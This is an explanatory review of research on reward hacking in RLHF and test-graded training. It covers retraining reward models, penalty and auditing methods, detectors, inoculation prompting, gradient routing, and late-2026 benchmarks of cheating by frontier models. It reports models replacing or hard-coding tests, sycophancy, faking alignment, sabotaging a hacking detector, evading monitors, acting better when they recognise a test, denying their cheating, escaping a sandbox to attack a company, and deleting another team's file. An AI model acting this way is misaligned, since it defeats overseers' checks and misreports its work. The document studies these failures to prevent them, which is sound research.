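After a one-time repair, the reward model stays the same while the policy keeps changing. The oldest remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this about once a week at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

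To measure how unreliable their reward models had become at high scores, researchers in one study split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The two reward models' scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

Bai and colleagues attributed this to a lack of high-scoring responses in the data. They therefore had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current policy, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. In a controlled test, they trained two reward models on 44,000 comparisons each, then trained a policy with each reward model. The first reward model's comparisons all came from early models, while the second's came equally from early models, best-of-n sampling and RLHF policies. Crowdworkers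 clearly preferred the second policy, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number.

Comparisons from later rounds are harder to learn from because the responses are all fairly good. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early responses, but on only 67% of comparisons between responses from RLHF policies. RLHF also makes a policy's responses less varied, so Bai and colleagues collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

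### Repeated rounds of collection

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* simulated four such rounds, with a gold reward model labelling responses to 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, provided each round's policy restarted from the original fine-tuned model. Training the reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked best.

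Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked worst. That policy hacked the reward model in the second round and did not recover, even though its reward model kept receiving new data. Every design still showed some over-optimisation after four rounds.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly collected preference data across 15 versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward models went out of date within months. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8% of September's live-chat comparisons but only 51.3% of December's, close to chance. A model retrained with the December data reached 66.9%. Changes in the users and the product, not just in the policy, may explain part of the decline.

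Regular retraining did not prevent a failure in the twelfth version. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored it higher than the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored it higher in only 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis.

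Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a sign of over-optimisation. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. But engagement is an imperfect measure of quality, because a chatbot might hold people's attention by flattering them.

The problem also occurs outside language models. *CoRe* (2026) found that a video generator needed only a few hundred updates to reach a region where a fixed reward model scored everything highly, so its method updates the reward model alongside the generator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cautions that this can also fail if the policy and the reward model settle into a form of hacking that is harder to notice.

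### Retraining on the exploits a policy found

Baldo and colleagues tested a more targeted repair on a policy that acts as a mental health counsellor. The reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained for 200 steps with 512 replies per step. The researchers measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which a language model plays the patient and a judge model rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

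With the reward model alone, the score rose throughout training, but MindEval peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Opening replies with "Okay" is an awkward exploit to correct with preference pairs. One such reply does no harm, and the reward model scores each reply separately, so it cannot detect how common the opening is. Yet a small reward advantage is enough to make it spread. Under the ideal solution to the RLHF objective with β = 0.05, an extra 0.3 points would multiply the odds of the opening by e⁶, or about 400, raising its share from 0.4% to about 62%. Pairs that always reject "Okay" could remove the advantage, but they might also train the reward model to penalise the word in general.

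To repair the reward model, Baldo and colleagues used a list of 20 faults, such as asking several questions at once, that a language model had found in high-scoring replies. They chose replies that had none of these faults and scored above the 75th percentile, and paired each with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so before retraining the reward model.

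Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on its test set, which was 78.48% before and 78.61% after. When a new policy was trained against the retrained model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept increasing.

Baldo and colleagues say the 15 faults found in this second run mostly differed from the first 20. Some were clearly new, including curt replies such as "Night." Many of the original faults involved wordiness, so the new pairs may have pushed the reward model too far towards brevity.

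But the two published lists overlap more than that description suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both under the same name. Both also include restating the client's words at length and explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion. The policy seems to have found new exploits while continuing to use some that the retraining was meant to remove.

The lists also depend on which replies the language model happened to read. Another run trained the policy in multi-turn conversations against the same original reward model, and the faults found there also only partly matched the first list. A new list is therefore weak evidence of new weaknesses. The fall in MindEval shows more directly that the repair failed.

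### Adding penalties during training

The alternative that Baldo and colleagues propose, Dynalize, leaves the reward model as it is and corrects its scores while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, each labelled as scoring above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for faults in the high-scoring replies and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller language model checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

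reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of penalties that apply)

with λ = 0.5. Suppose a padded reply with two listed faults scores 1.6 and a plain reply scores 0.9. After the penalties, the padded reply earns 0.6, so training now favours the plain one. Dynalize drops a penalty from the list once no sampled reply triggers it. The search for faults runs in the background, so training doesn't have to stop.

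The table gives quality at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. The creative writing scores are out of 100.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Creative writing, best | Creative writing, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With Dynalize, quality still fell slightly after its peak, but it ended above the best result from the reward model alone. In counselling, the largest gain was on the criterion for natural, unrepetitive language, which covers much of what the penalties target. Dynalize led by 1.14 points on that criterion late in training, and by 0.19 to 0.35 points on the other four, which include clinical accuracy.

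Dynalize also improved quality when the researchers combined it with the retrained reward model, so developers can use both. However, it cannot act until an exploit is common enough to notice, so "Okay" spread just as it had without Dynalize until the list included a penalty covering it.

### Scaling down suspicious rewards

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* describes a method that searches for exploits before the main training begins. A policy called the Hacker trains against a fixed reward model, while a small network called the Auditor learns to distinguish its exploits from good responses. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal representation of a response, which contains more information than the score. Leaving aside a KL penalty, the Hacker's reward is

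r(x, y) + 0.5 · log A(x, y)

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. The second term lowers the reward for exploits that the Auditor recognises, so the Hacker has to keep finding others.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good. To select likely exploits as negative examples for the Auditor, the method calculates

suspicion = (1 − C) · G

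G is the amount by which the response outscores the chosen answer, divided by the gap in score between the chosen and rejected answers. C measures how closely the response's difference from the rejected answer matches the chosen answer's, and is 1 when both differ in exactly the same direction in the reward model's representation. If the chosen answer scores 3, the rejected answer 1 and the Hacker's response 5, G is 1. The suspicion is then 0.1 if C is 0.9, because the response looks like a better version of the chosen answer, and 0.9 if C is 0.1.

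A new policy then trains on the reward r(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. In a test on responses that all scored highly, A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response at the genuine average keeps 79% of its score, and one at the exploit average keeps 4%. The scores have to be positive for this to work, because moving a negative score toward zero would raise it.

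The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by hard-coding outputs or altering the tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
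| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's examples | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced each of the three exploits more than the other methods did, without reducing the number of problems solved. Code gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

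Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's examples helped much less than using the Auditor. According to the paper, a policy can eventually get round a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every response throughout training. But the Auditor is also fixed during that training, so together with the reward model it forms a single unchanging reward function, which the policy might also learn to exploit if trained for longer. The comparison therefore supports using the reward model's internal representation, but it does not test whether continual updating is necessary.

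Better detection also explains only part of the improvement. A KL penalty alone cut the share of coding tasks that the policy gamed from 56.9% to 43.7%. Training with the Auditor includes a KL penalty, and the rate was 39.6% even with randomly selected negatives, when the Auditor was barely better than chance at recognising exploits.

### Transfer between exploits

The same experiments tested whether learning one exploit encourages others. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised the code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. An exploit left in one kind of task may therefore affect a policy's behaviour in others.

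Protection also extended to other types of exploit, but unevenly. The table shows how policies behaved when trained with an Auditor that had learned from one type of exploit or from all three.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
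| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length protected well against both, but code gaming remained common. The Auditor trained on all three exploits did nearly as well on each as the Auditor specialised in it, so developers would not need a separate Auditor for every known exploit.

The weaker transfer results are harder to interpret. When only training or only testing involved code gaming, the Auditor gave a genuine response a higher value than an exploit only 55% to 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. The policies still improved noticeably, perhaps because of the KL penalty.

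### Why Adv-RM's attacks stopped

Bukharin and colleagues found that Adv-RM's attacks no longer succeeded after two rounds of retraining, which seems to conflict with the counselling results. However, Adv-RM's attacks miss errors that its two reward models share, whereas the counselling policy could exploit any error in its reward model. The 36.4% rate of code gaming with Adv-RM also shows that its repair can leave other exploits.

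The length of training may also matter. In Adv-RM's experiments, ordinary training reached its best policy after about 50 steps in simulation and 80 with real preferences, and the repaired reward model allowed two to three times as many useful steps. Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps with larger batches, which gave their policy more opportunity to find exploits. If a test ends too soon, a repair that only delays hacking can appear to prevent it.

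A policy can take many training steps to start exploiting even a blatant error in its judge. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer without a box around the final result. A policy with planted examples of such answers began to exploit this only at step 150 of 300, after the judge had accepted about 300 of them. Without planted examples, only five of 76,800 responses left out the box, and the policy never learned the exploit. A long run without hacking may therefore mean that the policy didn't try the exploit often enough to learn it.

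The negative examples differed in kind as well as number. Adv-RM added about 1,000 pairs, each with a rejected response that outscored the chosen one. Baldo and colleagues added 15 times as many, but their chosen responses already had high scores. If the rejected responses had been spread evenly across the range of scores, the original reward model would already have ranked at least three quarters of the pairs correctly, and such pairs have less weight in training. The rejected responses probably scored higher than an even spread would imply, since the faults came from high-scoring responses, but many pairs may still have had little effect on the reward model.

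The tasks and policies differed too. Counselling conversations are similar, so one rewarded habit can spread to most replies, whereas general prompts call for more varied answers. The counselling policy was also larger than Adv-RM's 8-billion-parameter attacker and may have found subtler exploits. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model only once, and further rounds might have helped.

None of these experiments changed one factor at a time, so the relative importance of each factor is unknown. The two searches differed in what they could find, which is enough to reconcile the results.

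### Costs and fallible judges

Repeated collection needs new human judgements in every round, and training on the pooled data takes longer each time. Dynalize avoids this, but its judge has to check every reply. A run of 200 steps with 512 replies each requires 102,400 checks, plus 40 searches by the larger model. Adversarial Reward Auditing took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. It also requires access to the reward model's internal representation, which a developer using someone else's reward model may not have.

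Dynalize can miss rare but serious faults. The larger model must find evidence of a fault in replies to at least two of the 16 prompts it samples. If one reply in 1,000 gave dangerous advice, the chance of two or more appearing in a random sample of 32 replies would be about 0.05%. Across 40 searches, the chance of finding enough evidence would be about 2%.

The penalties may also discourage good replies. Five of the 20 counselling penalties apply to explanations of why a technique works or why a symptom matters, which some clients might find useful. These five are very similar, even though Dynalize checks for duplicate penalties. A reply that triggered three of them would lose 1.5 points, more than the average score of 1.00 that the policy trained without penalties reached late in training.

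One language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patients in MindEval and rated the conversations. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations, and both also gave higher ratings to the policy trained with Dynalize. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one judge, but all three may share biases that a clinician would not have.

The Auditor's reliability depends on the test. When it judged high-scoring responses, it marked 4% to 9% of good responses as exploits and missed 4% to 9% of exploits. On another measure, it gave a genuine response a higher value than an exploit 79% to 84% of the time. The low error rates would imply at least 85% on this measure, so the two sets of figures cannot come from the same test.

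The Auditor can also miss an exploit that resembles what labellers prefer. If labellers chose flattering answers, more flattery moves a response in the preferred direction, which raises C and lowers the suspicion. Collecting new comparisons from the same labellers would probably reproduce this error.

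## Does the approach work when answers are graded by tests?

Much current training has no learned reward model to repair. When a task has a checkable result, as in programming or mathematics, a program can grade each attempt. For code, the program usually runs unit tests, which compare a solution's output with known correct answers. Grading this way keeps labellers' biases out of the reward, but the policy can still cheat, for example by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

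Training on test-graded answers doesn't normally use preference pairs. The policy makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares their rewards. The negative example is a whole attempt that a detector has flagged as cheating. Developers can penalise the attempt by lowering its reward, or discard it so that it has no direct effect on training.

### Penalising and discarding

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, gives each attempt an advantage:

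advantage = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The group is all the attempts at one problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four of 16 attempts solve the problem, four cheat and eight fail without cheating. The grader gives 3.5 points to any attempt that passes the tests and 0.5 to a failed attempt in the right format. The table shows the advantages if the detector catches all four cheats.

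| Treatment of cheating | Correct attempts | Cheating attempts | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty of 3 points | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Discarded | +1.41 | No direct effect | −0.71 |

The penalty makes cheating less likely, while discarding only stops training from encouraging it.

A 2025 benchmark used these reward values to compare the two treatments on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The prompt for each programming problem mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the policy wrote its own function with that name, the new function replaced the real one. Before training, the policy cheated or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. After 200 steps with no countermeasure, it cheated in about 79% of attempts. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still tried to replace the tests.

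With a perfect detector, both treatments worked. Penalties kept the cheating rate at about zero, and discarding kept it at 0.9%. Both policies also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

The small rise when cheats were discarded may have come from correct solutions that also replaced the tests. The detector didn't count these as cheating, so they kept their full reward and became more common. Discarding the actual cheats did nothing to discourage replacing the tests, which both kinds of solution did.

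### Detectors that make mistakes

The researchers then tried less accurate detectors: the perfect detector with some of its verdicts flipped, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge.

A detector's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it prevented cheating. Penalties from a detector with 90% accuracy left an average cheating rate of 15%. The probe classified only 80% of attempts correctly during training, yet penalties based on it kept cheating at zero. The judge's accuracy fell to about 50%, but it still caught 85% to 95% of cheating attempts, and its penalties gave some protection. When the researchers used the judge to discard attempts instead, the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs.

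Lower detector accuracy made the policies worse at programming. A penalty applies to the whole attempt, so a false alarm discourages good code along with the supposed cheat, whereas discarding an honest attempt only wastes it. At the same detector accuracy, programming performance was about 2.3% higher with discarding than with penalties.

Results also varied widely between runs. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40% to 60%. The 15% average for the 90% detector came from three runs, and the model learned to cheat in only one of them. A method that fails in a third of runs still has a 30% chance of passing three in a row, so even the probe's lack of failures is weak evidence that it works.

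Chance may explain some of this variation. At the starting rate of 0.09%, a run of 200 steps with 256 attempts each would contain about 46 cheats, and a detector that catches 90% would miss about five. Whether those few rewarded cheats come early enough for the model to learn to cheat regularly could depend largely on luck.

The failed runs also revealed two specific problems. In one, the detector led the researchers to discard more than half of the attempts, so the cheats it missed made up a large share of what remained. In another, the penalty was too small. A caught cheat earned 0.5 points and a missed one earned 3.5, so with 90% detection the average was

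0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure earned 0.5, so cheating still earned a higher reward than failing honestly. The penalty would have had to exceed 3.33 points to remove this advantage, but a larger penalty also increases the damage from false alarms.

Language model judges can do better than the judge in this benchmark, which was a fairly small model used without step-by-step reasoning. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a judge highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming problems. Adding unit tests hidden from the agent improved detection very little.

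### The incentive to break rules

Penalties from an imperfect detector can favour cheating that the detector misses. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) extends this point to safety rules in general. An agent earns reward for completing its task and loses reward when a monitor detects a violation. If breaking the rules earns more on average even after penalties, training can favour breaking them.

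The benchmark's rewards show when this happens. Let s be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and q the chance that the detector catches a cheat. Ignoring false alarms, the average rewards are

honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s

cheating = 3.5 − 3q

Cheating therefore has a higher expected reward when the policy is less likely to succeed honestly than to escape detection (s < 1 − q). With 90% detection, this applies to problems that the policy solves less than 10% of the time. If the policy gets better at hiding its cheats and detection falls to 50%, it applies to all problems that the policy solves less than half the time.

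Baum argues that these incentives can lead an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles, when it should treat them as evidence of what its developers want. They can also favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent reasons towards a conclusion that permits breaking a rule, even if the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Separate alignment training may not solve the problem, because an agent that can distinguish it from task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training.

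Better monitors reduce the incentive to cheat, but Baum expects further training to make agents better at evading them. The benchmark results slightly support this. In runs where the agent learned to cheat despite a detector, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, whereas it changed little or improved in the other runs.

However, the incentive alone doesn't determine what a policy learns. In several runs with imperfect detectors, the policy never learned to cheat, even though some cheating would have increased its reward. As in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the policy has to produce an exploit often enough for training to reinforce it.

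### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Learning to cheat on tests can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Denison and colleagues had already found that milder gaming could lead to reward tampering in an artificial series of tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its models.

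Researchers first taught a model about several ways to cheat, through either extra training documents or prompts. They then trained it in environments where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, although they had not trained it to do any of these things. When they asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

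The researchers tried several remedies:

- Penalties that stopped the model from cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour.
- Ordinary RLHF safety training, which used chat-like prompts, made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was more effective.
- Changing the instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

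The result for ordinary safety training resembles the conditional obedience that Baum describes. The model learned to behave well, but only in settings like those used in the training.

The experiment does not show how often such misbehaviour would arise by itself, because the researchers told the model about the cheats and chose environments vulnerable to them. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested open models and found less consistent effects.

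It is also uncertain how often test-based training makes a model a reward seeker, meaning one that acts to satisfy its grader. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a method to check this, which uses synthetic documents to teach a model the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as users or the law, and then tests which preferences it follows. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 and found that test-based training had not made it a reward seeker.

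### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

The change of instructions in Anthropic's study is an example of inoculation prompting. During training, developers ask for the behaviour they want to prevent, then remove the request before using the model. They aim to make the model associate the behaviour with the request, so that it is less likely to produce the behaviour without it.

The request can also reduce how much each example changes the model. Suppose a model cheats with probability p and otherwise answers honestly. Training on an example of cheating pushes up the log-odds of cheating with a strength of 1 − p. If the request raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1, because the model is already likely to cheat when asked. Similarly, preference pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little weight in training.

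In reinforcement learning, asking the model to cheat also makes it cheat more often, so there are more cheats to learn from. Training may therefore reinforce cheating more in total than it would without the request. Whether the method works then depends on how closely the model associates cheating with the request.

The 2025 benchmark tested several such prompts and found modest protection that varied widely between runs. Some policies rarely cheated after the prompt was removed, while others cheated almost as much as policies trained without it. The most protective prompt told the policy that passing the tests was its only objective and described the loophole, but it also reduced programming performance the most.

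These results don't conflict with Anthropic's. Anthropic's study measured whether cheating still led to other misbehaviour, and the benchmark measured whether the policy would still cheat without the prompt. Inoculation prompting could prevent the other misbehaviour without preventing the cheating.

### Confining the cheating to removable parameters

Another approach lets the policy learn to cheat, but in a part of the network that developers later delete. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

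The researchers freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to each layer, a retain adapter for behaviour they want to keep and a forget adapter for behaviour they want to remove. Both are active while the policy attempts the main tasks. If the detector doesn't flag an attempt, training updates both adapters. If it does, training updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

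The detector never changes the reward, so the policy gets no extra reward for evading it. The researchers also train the retain adapter alone on related tasks, preferably ones without loopholes, to help it work by itself.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers into an expression that equalled a target. The model returned both a solution and the code to test it, so it could cheat in three ways. It could replace the test with one that always passed, remove the check that each number was used only once, or substitute an easier problem. The detector caught every replaced test but missed the other two cheats.

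With penalties, the policy stopped replacing the test but removed the check in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the detector would have seen no cheating. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, which is unsurprising because a penalty can't deter a cheat that the detector never catches.

With GRAFT, the policy replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, all three kinds of cheating fell to nearly zero. On versions of the problems that didn't allow cheating, the policy's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers instead updated both adapters on every attempt, deleting one still left a cheating rate of about 22%, so keeping the updates separate helped reduce cheating.

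The undetected cheats never became common in this experiment, probably because the policy could already earn full reward by replacing the test. That can't explain all of GRAFT's results, since undetected cheats persisted throughout training in some smaller experiments. Ward and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms, though the evidence for either is limited. The forget adapter may make undetected cheats so likely that they cause little further learning, as in inoculation prompting. It may instead absorb most of the updates from them because it already represents similar behaviour.

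In one of the smaller experiments, a model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana. The answer "yellow" earned 1 point, and words such as "actually" and "indeed" each earned an extra 0.1. The detector caught "actually" but not "indeed", so penalties led the policy to use "indeed" consistently. Across six such tasks, models trained with GRAFT exploited the reward less than those trained with any other method tested, and still improved on the intended task. However, the retain adapter's separate training used some penalties here, so these results do not come from GRAFT's basic method alone.

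The largest test used Qwen3-32B and a fixed set of recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. On 99 new tasks whose prompts explicitly asked for cheating, the model trained with GRAFT never cheated. The untrained model and one trained only on honest sessions each cheated about 30% of the time.

Without those prompts, most methods had cheating rates below about 5%, and it was unclear whether GRAFT was better. Each method had only one training run. The researchers acknowledge that refusing to cheat even on request may be undesirable, because the model is ignoring its instructions.

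GRAFT can also remove useful abilities. Honest attempts update both adapters, so some of what the model learns from them is lost when the forget adapter is removed. If the policy cheats on every attempt during training, it has no honest solutions to learn from. The method can also fail to remove undetected cheats that don't resemble the detected ones. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and their reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules as detectors. They did not test language model judges, which are a likely choice in practice.

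### Warnings attached to examples

Another kind of negative example is a text that describes a cheat and warns against it. Ordinary training on documents teaches a model to predict the whole text, including the description of the cheat. The warning is only more text to predict, whereas the label in a preference pair determines whether training raises or lowers the response's score.

An informal research note from 2026 tested such warnings on Qwen3-30B-A3B. One group of models trained on documents describing three ways to cheat on programming tests, two of which would work in the later training. A second group trained on the same documents with warnings at the start and end that the information was false. A third group saw no documents. All three groups then trained on 93 programming problems with flawed tests.

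The warnings did not stop the models from learning about the cheats. When asked about reward hacking, both groups trained on the documents mentioned the cheats much more often than the original model did. Both also cheated at similar rates during the later training, while the group trained without documents did not learn to cheat. But the models mostly cheated by writing the expected test answers directly into their code, rather than by using the cheats described in the documents.

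This is weak evidence that the documents caused the cheating. The group without documents spent most of its training learning to write short answers in the right format, so it had less opportunity to explore. Each group had only two training runs, and the final test had ten problems. The note also reports scores for wider misbehaviour before the programming training, which were 0.062 and 0.142 with ordinary documents and 0.147 and 0.073 with warnings. These scores varied more between runs than between groups, so they show no clear effect of the warnings.

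Warnings can also fail when a model reads an example without training on it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Showing agents a list of forbidden cheats may therefore prompt them to cheat.

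### Cheating by leading models in late 2026

Reward hacking remains common in some leading models and rare in others. The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often an agent cheats while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

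| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Because the test compares finished models, it can't show which training methods reduced cheating.

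Other tests give much higher rates for some of the same models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, and Fable 5.2 about 10%. Fable 5.2's rate may be lower partly because it can recognise tests. On one of these tasks, adding a line saying that the environment was measuring agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%.

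The post describes its findings as tentative, and they cover only a few tasks. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a low reward-hacking score may overstate how honestly it behaves in ordinary use. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in a more ordinary programming task, and some of its apparently honest solutions misreported the numbers in its code.

Cyber security tasks have produced especially high rates of cheating. All five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested in July 2026 cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). That month, OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's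 automatic scorer.

Telling models not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Strict warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but they increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

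Developers can also fix the graders so that they no longer reward cheating. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, after its pre-release checks failed to reveal severe misalignment behind several cyber security incidents. It has also added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking challenge with no permitted solution, and warns that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.
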